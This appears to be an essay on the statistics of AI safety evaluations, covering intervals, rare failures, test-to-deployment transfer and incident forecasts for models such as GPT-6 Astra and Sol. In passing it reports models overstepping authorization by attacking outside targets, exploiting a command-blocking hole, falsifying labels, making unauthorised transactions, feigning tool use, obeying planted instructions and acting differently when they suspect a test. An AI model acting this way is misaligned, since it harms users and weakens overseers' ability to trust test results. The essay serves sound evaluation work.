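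For some tests, a program can check the outcome directly. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, a program checks whether each injected instruction worked, so the result doesn't depend on how the model explains its actions.

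## Small counts and zero failures

Even with a perfect grader, the number of failures varies from run to run. When failures are rare and independent, the count has a standard deviation of about its own square root. In the comparison on 54,218 coding tasks, that is about 8.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 severity-3 flags and 5.8 for GPT-6 Astra's 34. The difference of 39 flags has a standard deviation of √(73 + 34), or about 10.3. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 59 flags. Dividing both ends by the number of tasks gives the interval for the absolute difference.

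For the relative risk, statisticians work with logarithms:

standard error of log(relative risk) ≈ √(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.21

Multiplying 0.21 by 1.96 gives 0.41, and e^0.41 is 1.5. Dividing and multiplying the relative risk of 0.47 by 1.5 gives the two limits.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.47 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| Relative reduction | 53% | 30% to 69% |
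| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| Difference per 10,000 tasks | 7.2 | 3.5 to 10.9 |
| Difference per million tasks | 719 | 345 to 1,093 |

Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for Astra's lower count, but "roughly half as many flags" could mean anything from 30% to 69% fewer. The number of tasks hardly affects the interval for the ratio. With the same 107 flags on five million tasks, it would still be 0.31 to 0.70, so citing "more than 54,000 tasks" makes the ratio sound more precise than it is.

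The result for GPT-6 Sol is weaker. It had 42 flags against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 36% reduction with an interval from 6% to 57%. Dividing Astra's relative risk by GPT-6 Sol's gives 0.73, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.3, so these data don't show which of the two improved more over GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Matched tasks

These intervals treat the two models' results as independent, but both models did the same tasks. Some tasks probably tempt any model to overstep, for example because a password is lying in a settings file. A paired analysis removes this shared variation by looking only at the tasks on which the models differ. If b is the number of tasks where the monitor flagged only Sol, and c the number where it flagged only Astra, then:

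difference in flags = b − c

standard error ≈ √(b + c)

The difference is 39 regardless of how many tasks the monitor flagged both models on, but the standard error depends on that number. OpenAI did not publish it, and it could be anything from 0 to 34.

| Both flagged | Only Sol | Only Astra | Difference per 10,000 tasks | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 34 | 3.5 to 10.9 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
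| 17 | 56 | 17 | 4.1 to 10.3 | 0.33 to 0.65 |
| 34 | 39 | 0 | 4.9 to 9.5 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

Treating the runs as independent gives practically the same intervals as no overlap, so it is the cautious choice here.

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether b and c differ by more than the numbers of heads and tails would in a series of fair coin tosses. Evaluators already have the data and tools to run it. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which compares how safely models respond to the same prompts, reports b and c for every pair of models, and an evaluation tool from NVIDIA runs the exact version of the test on the problems that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

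The exact version of the test matters when the p-value is close to the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, in which the approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. With a cutoff of 0.05, a developer could have reported a difference using the approximate test or no difference using the exact test, from the same answers.

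The same counts help with planning. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives the smallest true difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 × √(b + c) failures. With 107 flags and no overlap, that is 29 flags. Astra's gap of 39 exceeds this threshold, but GPT-6 Sol's gap of 24 does not. This doesn't invalidate the GPT-6 Sol result, whose interval excludes zero, but if the true gap were 24, more than a third of repeat tests would fail to detect it.

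### The rule of three

If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table applies the rule to results of zero for Astra and for dots, the always-on agents that run on Astra.

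| Test | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-4 flags in simulated coding tasks | 0 of 54,218 | 0.006% |
| Attack emails sent to dots in bulk | 0 of 16,600 | 0.018% |
| Attack emails refined after each failure | 0 of 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Tasks with misleading hints | 0 of 151 | 2.0% |
| Tasks in which the user's permission changed | 0 of 17 | 16% |

The last row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor below about 30 trials. All five tests had an observed failure rate of 0%, but the upper bound on the true failure rate is much lower in some tests than in others.

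The limits for the attack emails are also too optimistic. The 16,600 emails went to only 100 simulated agents, and if each agent tends either to resist all its emails or to fall for several, the test provides less information than 16,600 independent trials would. Counting agents instead of emails gives an upper limit of 3%.

Two of OpenAI's most striking results are that Astra made no attempts in the tests of blocked commands and planted hacking targets, but OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs for either. In the blocked-command test, Sol exploited a hole in the blocking system in 0.3% of runs. Sol must therefore have had at least 286 runs, because one case in fewer runs would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra also had 286, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1%.

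*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a result of zero failures would be misleading. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none in a 313-prompt test. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest test suite the paper reviewed had 2,100.

Two configurations with zero observed failures can't be ranked either. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all didn't attack the planted targets, but one of them could still be several times as likely to attack as another. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem with a base model and its fine-tuned version. Two thousand runs of each typically produce no failures, so a developer can't tell whether the fine-tuning helped. The paper proposes altering the model so that failures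 become common, measuring the failure rate of the altered model, and using it to estimate the original rate. This takes fewer runs but adds assumptions about how the altered model relates to the original.

#### What a zero leaves open

The rule of three accounts only for chance variation in the test that produced the zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they followed. In AI tests, thoroughness depends largely on the grader. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

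The test may also differ from the settings that matter. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero on the planted targets "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world, because the test involved just two planted services and unusually hard challenges. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, so the warning was justified. More runs on the planted targets would not have revealed this behavior, however many there were.

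### Two lopsided comparisons

The institute also ran its challenges with a task description that ruled out internet access more explicitly. Apollo Research compared how often Sol and Astra falsified data labels. In both comparisons, one failure rate was far higher than the other.

| | Original wording v. reworded | Sol v. Astra on false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 60 of 499 v. 2 of 500 | 36 of 100 v. 17 of 10,000 |
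| Rates | 12.0% v. 0.4% | 36% v. 0.17% |
| Relative risk | 30 (7 to 122) | 212 (123 to 364) |
| Difference in points | 11.6 (8.9 to 14.8) | 35.8 (27 to 46) |

The institute's relative risk of 30 is very imprecise because it depends on two failures. With one fewer failure it would have been 60, and with one more it would have been 20, while the absolute difference would have changed only to 11.8 or 11.4 points. As a relative reduction, the result is 97%, with an interval from 86% to 99%. The uncertainty is the same, but it looks much smaller because large relative risks all convert to reductions close to 100%.

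In Apollo's comparison, the absolute difference has a wide interval because Apollo ran Sol only 100 times. Astra's rate is so close to zero that the difference nearly equals Sol's rate. The relative risk is uncertain mainly because Astra had only 17 failures. More runs of Sol would therefore make the difference much more precise but barely narrow the interval for the relative risk. Even if Sol's rate were known exactly, that interval would run from about 130 to 340.

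Apollo also ran Astra 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate labels would harm AI models' welfare, and found no false labels. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015% for the failure rate. The interval for the 17 failures in 10,000 starts at about 0.11%, so the explanation clearly made a difference, although we can't calculate a ratio.

None of these intervals accounts for a model behaving better because it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Because of this, and because Apollo had only three days, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The 10,000 runs give a precise estimate for only one simulated research task.

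### Standard errors for AI tests

AI developers were slow to adopt even basic error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard methods for them. For a single failure rate p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Miller, who works at Anthropic, also recommended analysing paired differences when two models answer the same questions, and adjusting for clusters, which are groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was about three times the simple one. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. Safety tests have the same problem when they reuse a few scenarios many times. OpenAI's summary doesn't include the number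 of different challenges behind the institute's 499 and 500 samples, so the intervals above may be too narrow.

Miller's method assumes that the estimate varies in a bell curve around the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It fails most clearly when a test records no failures, because p × (1 − p) is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never fail. They also simulated thousands of test results from known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The adjustment for clusters didn't make the method reliable on small tests.

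For rare failures, a few hundred questions can still be too few, because the number of failures matters more than the number of trials. The institute's 2 failures in 500 samples show this. The bell-curve interval runs from −0.15% to 0.95%, which includes impossible rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors:

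limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 0.11% to 1.45%.

They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then update on the data. After no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. The Bayesian method extends easily to differences, odds ratios, and clustered or paired data. But the equal starting probabilities are an assumption, and they affect the result more when there are few data.

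*PresenceBench* (2026) tested the same models with and without an added policy for responding to users, and found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with the policy and 1 in 72 without. The observed failure rate was six times as high with the policy, but because there were only seven failures in total, the interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 49. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. *PresenceBench* calls this a "sparse observed imbalance" and does not claim that the policy is harmful. Concluding that the policy is safe would also be wrong, because the probability that it raises the failure rate is about 97% if every failure rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, as in Bowyer and colleagues.

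In early 2026, NIST published two documents on AI testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. *New Report*, on the statistical models of Keller and colleagues, explains that the interval for a model's accuracy can be narrower for a fixed set of questions than for all similar questions. This means two models can differ clearly on the test without a clear difference in general. In a safety test, rerunning the same scenarios helps only up to a point if the evaluator wants to know about other scenarios.

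### Reporting small counts

As failures become rarer, ratios become unstable before differences do. The number needed to harm is undefined when the observed difference is zero, and its interval is unbounded when the interval for the difference includes zero. The smaller of the two failure counts limits the precision of a relative risk or odds ratio. The table shows how far the 95% interval would extend on either side of a relative risk if the other configuration's rate were known exactly.

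| Failures by the safer configuration | Divide and multiply the ratio by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 34 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

When the safer configuration has fewer than about ten failures, the reported ratio can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists reporting only the absolute difference as one of the current recommendations for when a configuration has no failures. An expected number of incidents has the same relative uncertainty as the absolute difference, but a wide interval is easier to notice when it covers hundreds of incidents.

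Developers can avoid most of these problems by reporting the numbers of failures and trials for both configurations, because readers can then calculate any interval they need. The institute's result would read "60 of 499 samples against 2 of 500, a fall of 11.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 14.8)". For the misleading hints given to dots, "0.00% across 151 tasks" would become "0 of 151 tasks, with an upper limit of 2.0%". The two decimal places in OpenAI's version suggest a precision that would require tens of thousands of tasks.

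## From test results to real use: which measures carry over

A narrow confidence interval shows only that a result would probably recur on similar prompts, and safety tests rarely resemble ordinary use. Developers fill these tests with difficult cases because ordinary ones would produce too few failures to compare. OpenAI drew the main safety benchmarks in the Astra card from real conversations, but chose ones that its existing models still handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" and gives similar warnings about its tests covering teenagers, mental health and factual errors.

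### When a ratio carries over

Suppose prompts like those in a test make up a share w of real traffic, and neither model ever fails on the rest. Then:

failure rate in use = w × failure rate on the test

absolute difference in use = w × absolute difference on the test

relative risk in use = (w × new rate) ÷ (w × old rate) = relative risk on the test

The table shows the result if failures on the test fall from 20% to 10% and w is 1%.

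| Measure | On the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's failure rate | 20% | 0.2% |
| New model's failure rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Relative risk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Difference in points | 10 | 0.1 |
| Number needed to harm | 10 | 1,000 |

The relative risk carries over even if nobody knows w, which is the best argument for reporting it from a test full of hard cases. (The odds ratio moves slightly because it approaches the relative risk as failures become rare.)

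However, this works only if ordinary prompts never cause failures. Suppose instead that the old model fails on 0.05% of ordinary prompts and the new model on 0.2%.

| Prompts | Share of traffic | Old model's failures per 100,000 prompts | New model's failures per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 200 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50 | 198 |
| All | 100% | 250 | 298 |

The test shows that failures halved, but in use they rise from 0.25% to 0.30%. The overall relative risk is a weighted average:

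relative risk in use = s × relative risk on hard prompts + (1 − s) × relative risk on ordinary prompts

Here s is the share of the old model's failures that came from hard prompts. In the example s is 80%, so the relative risk in use is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2. The test wrongly showed the new model to be safer, even though hard prompts caused most of the old model's failures.

A developer could easily detect an improvement on hard prompts and miss a regression on ordinary ones. About 200 hard prompts per model give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%. A rise from 0.05% to 0.15% on ordinary prompts is enough to cancel that benefit, but detecting it takes nearly 16,000 ordinary prompts per model.

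In *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010) describe the same problem in medicine. Their hypothetical treatment cuts every patient's risk from a disease by a quarter, but seriously harms 1% of patients over five years. Bad outcomes fall from 30% to 23.5% in the quarter of patients at high risk, and rise from 2% to 2.5% in everyone else. Across the whole trial, bad outcomes fall from 9% to 7.75%, although the treatment leaves three quarters of the patients worse off. If only 5% of patients in ordinary practice were at high risk, the treatment would raise the overall rate from 3.4% to 3.55%.

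### Tests built from an older model's mistakes

How developers choose hard cases can also bias the ratio. For one jailbreak test in the Astra card, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to get past GPT models. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. Its factual accuracy test uses conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and one of the two metrics is whether the new model repeats that error.

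Suppose an old model and a new model each fail on 2% of all prompts, but share only half of those failures. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model would fail 100% of the time and the new one 50%. The new model would seem twice as safe, although both fail equally often across all prompts. A test made up of the new model's failures would make the old model seem twice as safe. Developers can avoid this by choosing prompts without looking at either model's answers, or by running a fresh attack against each model with the same number of attempts.

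### One update, measured twice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) allows a rare comparison between test results and real use. OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, then estimated how much undesired responses had fallen in both difficult test conversations and real traffic.

| Subject | Old failure rate on the test | New failure rate on the test | Reduction on the test | Reduction in real traffic |
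|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test results matched the direction of the change in real traffic for all three subjects, and were close to its size for self-harm. For the other two subjects, the test overstated the improvement. On psychosis and mania, the update reduced failures to about 11% of the old model's level on the test, but to 35% in real traffic. A forecast based on the test's ratio would therefore have predicted less than a third of the failures that remained in real traffic.

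The comparison is imperfect because the reduction for self-harm in real traffic also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. OpenAI also accepts some false positives when it searches traffic for such rare conversations, which makes a relative reduction look smaller.

OpenAI doesn't publish failure rates in real traffic, so readers can't calculate the absolute differences there. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the test's rates applied to all of these messages, the improvement of 14 percentage points would prevent 7 failures per 100,000 messages overall. The true number is probably lower, because the test conversations were harder than most.

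### What evaluators need to know about real use

Colnet and colleagues work out what researchers need to know about a new population to apply a trial's result to it. For AI, the population is the mix of tasks people give the system.

An evaluator can carry over the failure rates themselves by sorting the test prompts into types, measuring both configurations on each type, and averaging each configuration's rates, weighted by each type's share of real traffic. The evaluator can then calculate all five measures from the two averages. But the types have to capture every feature that both affects the failure rate and is more or less common in real use than on the test, such as language or conversation length.

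Alternatively, the evaluator can carry over only the effect of the change on each type of prompt. The types then need to capture only the features that alter that effect. In one of Colnet and colleagues' simulations, four features affected the outcome and differed between the two populations, but only two altered the absolute difference. Those two were enough to carry over the absolute difference, while the other measures required all four.

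This is because the overall difference depends only on how common each type of prompt is, while the overall relative risk also depends on where the old model's failures occur, as s did in the earlier example. The odds ratio and the number needed to harm can't be averaged in this way.

In *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to those two measures. Their method requires knowing the outcomes without the treatment in the new population. They point out that researchers may have this information when nobody there has received the treatment yet. Similarly, a developer about to replace a model can use its logs to estimate the old model's failure rate for each type of prompt.

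The evaluator still has to decide which effect measure to hold constant. Suppose the old model fails on 20% of test prompts of some type but only 1% of the milder versions that real users send. The table shows the new model's predicted failure rate in use for two possible test results. The success ratio is the new model's success rate divided by the old model's.

| Measure held constant | If failures on the test fall from 20% to 10% | If failures on the test rise from 20% to 30% |
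|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | −9% (impossible) | 11% |
| Relative risk | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Odds ratio | 0.45% | 1.7% |
| Success ratio | −11% (impossible) | 13% |

When the change removes failures, only the two ratios based on failures give possible answers. When it adds failures, all four answers are possible, but the highest is nearly nine times the lowest.

### Removing failures and adding them

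Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette to explain why the direction of the change matters. The game kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived. Playing raises the risk of dying within the next month from 1% to 17.5% in one group, and from 40% to 50% in another. The absolute difference is 16.5 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, and the relative risk is 17.5 in the first and 1.25 in the second. Only the success ratio, the ratio of survival rates, is the same in both groups, at five sixths.

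If a cure saved one in six of the people who would otherwise have died, its relative risk of death would be the same at any baseline risk. A benefit can affect only people who would have had the bad outcome without it, while a harm can affect only people who would have been fine.

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, trace this idea to a 1958 paper by the Canadian biostatistician Mindel Sheps, who recommended counting failures when a treatment lowers the risk and successes when it raises it. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers in fields from entomology to philosophy have since reached the same idea independently.

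Huitfeldt and colleagues defend the rule with a causal argument about penicillin, which causes a severe allergic reaction in people with certain genes. If those genes are equally common in two groups, penicillin causes a reaction in the same share of the people who would otherwise not have had one, even if one group has more allergic reactions from other causes. The relative risk would be constant instead only if some people had a gene that protected them from every allergy as long as they avoided penicillin, which is far-fetched.

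The choice of measure can greatly change the predicted risk. An Israeli study found that people were 3.2 times as likely to develop heart inflammation after Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, a doctor using this ratio would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. The study's success ratio, which compares the chances of avoiding heart inflammation with and without the vaccine, is 0.999973 and gives a predicted risk of about 1.0027%. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider the second prediction much more realistic.

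When failures are rare, holding the success ratio constant is almost the same as holding the absolute difference constant. The rule then becomes "relative benefits and absolute harms", which some doctors had already recommended. The rule is for predicting risks in a new group. A report can then present the predicted benefits and harms in the same format, which avoids the mismatched reporting that Brown and de Barra criticise.

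Huitfeldt and colleagues describe their argument as purely theoretical and say that researchers still need to test whether success ratios are stable in practice. The argument also depends on two strong assumptions, and AI comparisons often violate both.

One assumption is that the change either only prevents failures or only causes them. A filter that can only block outputs meets this assumption because it may remove harmful answers but can't create them. Replacing one model with another usually violates it. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, so the switch probably removed some failures and added others.

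The other assumption is that whatever triggers the extra failures is unrelated to the existing risk. This is plausible if a new tool has a bug that deletes files regardless of the task, but not if the new model has become more willing to answer dangerous questions, because few ordinary prompts contain them. In the second case, the table's prediction of 13% would be far too high, and the relative risk would give a better estimate. A developer therefore needs to look at what went wrong in the individual failures before choosing a measure.

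### Applying a ratio to a local baseline

Medical guidelines mostly use a simpler approach. Alonso-Coello and colleagues describe the one recommended by GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, and by the Cochrane Collaboration. Reviewers apply the relative risk from the trials to the baseline risk of each group of patients that doctors can identify, which gives a separate absolute difference for each group.

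For instance, *Effectiveness of Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir for Outpatients in the Era of Omicron*, a review of a COVID-19 drug, uses baseline risks of hospitalisation of 0.16%, 2.2% and 8.9% for patients at low, moderate and high risk. If a drug halved the risk in each group, doctors would need to treat 1,250 low-risk, 91 moderate-risk or 22 high-risk patients to prevent one hospitalisation.

A company could do the same with Astra's relative risk of 0.47. If it recorded 5 serious failures in 10,000 tasks with Sol, it would expect about 2.7 fewer with Astra.

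*Incorporating uncertainty in the baseline risk* points out that the usual interval for such predictions, the default in the standard Cochrane and GRADE software, includes the uncertainty in the ratio but wrongly treats the baseline as exact. For the company, this interval would run from 1.5 to 3.5 fewer failures per 10,000 tasks. Since the baseline is estimated from only five failures, a more realistic interval is roughly 1 to 7 fewer.

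The larger problem is assuming that the ratio is the same at every baseline. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, note that this assumption rests only on observation, not theory. In their own model, patients at moderate risk benefit most. AI systems could easily show a similar pattern, because neither configuration fails on the easiest prompts and both may fail on the hardest. A test of only the hardest prompts would then understate the improvement.

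### The settings that users get

The configuration tested can also differ from the one in real use. OpenAI ran its workplace tests with and without the written approval policy, which users get by default.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra's failure rate | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Relative reduction | 82% | 63% |
| Difference in points | 15.4 | 5.0 |
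| Odds ratio | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Number needed to harm | 6.5 | 20 |

With the policy, Astra's advantage is smaller on every measure, and the absolute difference is a third of what it is without the policy. It would be accurate to say that Astra causes 82% fewer failures, but only in a configuration that most users don't have. Failure rates in ordinary use are probably lower still, because OpenAI designed the tasks to tempt the models into mistakes.

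Astra's advantage over Sol shrinks under the policy because the policy and the new model prevent many of the same failures. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. Adding the policy cut this by 30.6 percentage points, and switching to Astra without the policy cut it by 31.2. Doing both cut it by only 33.7 points, to 4.3%. Astra therefore made 82% fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol without the policy, but only 42% fewer with it. For unauthorised messages to outsiders, where the policy helped Sol much less, Astra's advantage barely changed, from 87% without the policy to 83% with it.

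Several other results in the card come from configurations that users don't normally get. In OpenAI's two deception tests, Sol's failure rates were 4 and 10 times Astra's, but OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such deception. If those instructions help Sol more than Astra, as the approval policy did, these ratios will be smaller in real use.

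The comparison on 54,218 coding tasks is more realistic in this respect because both models ran in the production version of Codex. But all the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so OpenAI treats the 53% reduction as evidence about risks inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Williams and colleagues say that models can generally recognise pre-release evaluations, which is one reason the researchers re-run real conversations instead. The next section covers how well re-running conversations predicts failure rates.

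If a model fails less often during a test than in real use, the results are distorted in the same way as when a grader misses failures. If the two models being compared avoid the same share of their usual failures during the test, the relative risk is still correct but the absolute difference is too small. If the shares differ, all five measures are wrong, and running the test more times would not correct them.

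In the coding comparison, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Even if neither model ever failed when its reasoning showed these signs, correcting for the difference in suspicion rates would reduce Astra's advantage only from 53% to about 50%.

Astra's advantage was 53% across all tasks and 57% on the tasks where neither model voiced suspicion. If suspicion had hidden many of Astra's failures, removing the tasks where either model voiced it should have made the advantage smaller. The increase is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that voiced suspicion explains the improvement.

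Unwritten suspicion of being tested is harder to rule out, especially since Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Such suspicion would explain the whole improvement only if it led Astra to avoid 53% of its usual failures and Sol to avoid none. That seems unlikely for re-runs of real coding tasks, but a smaller effect is possible. OpenAI relies more on its realism check, in which a judge model often mistook Astra's re-runs for the originals.

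The problem is more serious in artificial tests. At one high reasoning setting in Apollo Research's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples and GPT-5.5's in 28%. If both models had the same measured failure rate but never failed in the samples that mentioned evaluation, Astra's real rate would be about 23% higher than GPT-5.5's.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, if it takes risks because it believes nothing is real. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, its 60 attacks in 499 samples would be a poor guide to real use. But Astra could also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. The institute notes that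 in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their assigned task.

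## Expected incidents in a deployment

An expected number of incidents starts with the failure rate in real use and the volume of use over a stated period, counted in the same unit. Two more factors turn failures into harmful incidents:

expected incidents = failure rate in use × volume × share that safeguards miss × share of those that end in harm

Suppose an organisation gives a coding agent a million tasks a month, and the severity-3 flag rates from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks apply to them. Suppose also that safeguards stop 80% of the flagged failures, and that one in ten of the remaining failures does real harm. The last two figures are invented for illustration.

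| Per month | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Severity-3 failures | 1,346 | 627 |
| Missed by safeguards (20%) | 269 | 125 |
| Ending in harm (10%) | 27 | 13 |

The safeguard factor should account only for safeguards that were missing from the test that produced the failure rate. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, so a forecast based on those tests would need the factor. If the classifiers had been on, applying the factor would count their effect twice.

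The result also depends on the share of failures that safeguards stop. If they stopped 90% of Sol's failures but only 80% of Astra's, they would miss 135 from Sol and 125 from Astra, and Astra's advantage would almost disappear. This could happen if the safeguards rely on reading the model's reasoning, because Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

Counts also help estimate reviewers' workload. Astra's 627 severity-3 flags a month is about 21 a day, which a small team could check. It would also produce about 4,500 flags a day at severity 1 or 2.

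### When growth cancels an improvement

If a new model has a lower failure rate but people use it more, the total number of failures can still rise. The total stays the same when use grows by:

break-even growth = 1 ÷ relative risk

Astra's break-even growth factor is 73 ÷ 34, or 2.15. At 2.15 million tasks a month, Astra would produce as many severity-3 flags as Sol did at one million. At five million tasks it would produce about 3,100, more than twice Sol's old total, although "53% fewer flags" would still describe the rate accurately. The 95% interval for the relative risk (0.31 to 0.70) gives a break-even factor of 1.4 to 3.2.

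A developer can calculate this figure without revealing how much people use its products, but it holds only if the kind of work stays the same. Users may give a more capable model longer and riskier tasks, which would raise the failure rate per task and lower the break-even growth.

### The chance of at least one incident

For the worst failures, people may care less about the average number than about whether any will happen. If failures are independent and rare, the chance of none in N uses, (1 − p)^N, is close to e^(−pN). Since pN is the expected count:

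chance of at least one incident = 1 − e^(−expected count)

| Expected count | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

An expected count of 1 therefore leaves a 37% chance of no incident. When the expected count is above about 3, the chance of at least one incident is so close to 100% that it no longer distinguishes configurations, and the count is more useful.

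Astra received no severity-4 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, but the upper limit on its rate still allows up to 55 a month in a deployment that runs a million tasks a month. To keep the chance of any such flag in a month below 5%, the expected monthly count would have to be about 0.05 or less. Showing this by testing alone would take about 60 million tasks without a severity-4 flag.

#### Linked failures

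The expected count is still correct when failures are linked, but the formula for the chance of at least one incident is not, because it assumes failures are independent. Suppose a faulty update goes out in one month out of 100 and causes 100 incidents that month, and there are none in other months. The expected count is 1 a month, but the chance of any incident in a given month is 1%, not the 63% the formula gives. A company that planned for one incident a month would not be ready for 100 in the same month.

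Agents that influence each other can also fail together. In a sample of runs on OpenAI's planted hacking targets, Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them 43% of the time, compared with under 4% for Astra. On OpenAI's simulated message board, Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. With a model like Sol, one message on a real board could cause many failures at once.

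When attackers adapt, last month's failure rate gives too low a forecast for this month. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and share it, so the failure rate rises after the first success.

### How accurately developers can forecast the rate

The most detailed evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' study of deployment simulation. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared forecasts for three new models with the rates the same graders later found in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release.

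According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table gives some GPT-5.4 results as counts per million responses, alongside the previous model's real rate.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 250 | 159 | 159 |
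| Lying about tools | 650 | 1,982 | 2,068 |
| Extremist content | 9 | 13 | 46 |
| Fabricated facts | 2,677 | 1,272 | 3,223 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 110 | 17 | 352 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall from 110 to 17 cases per million responses. Instead it rose to 352, about 21 times the forecast.

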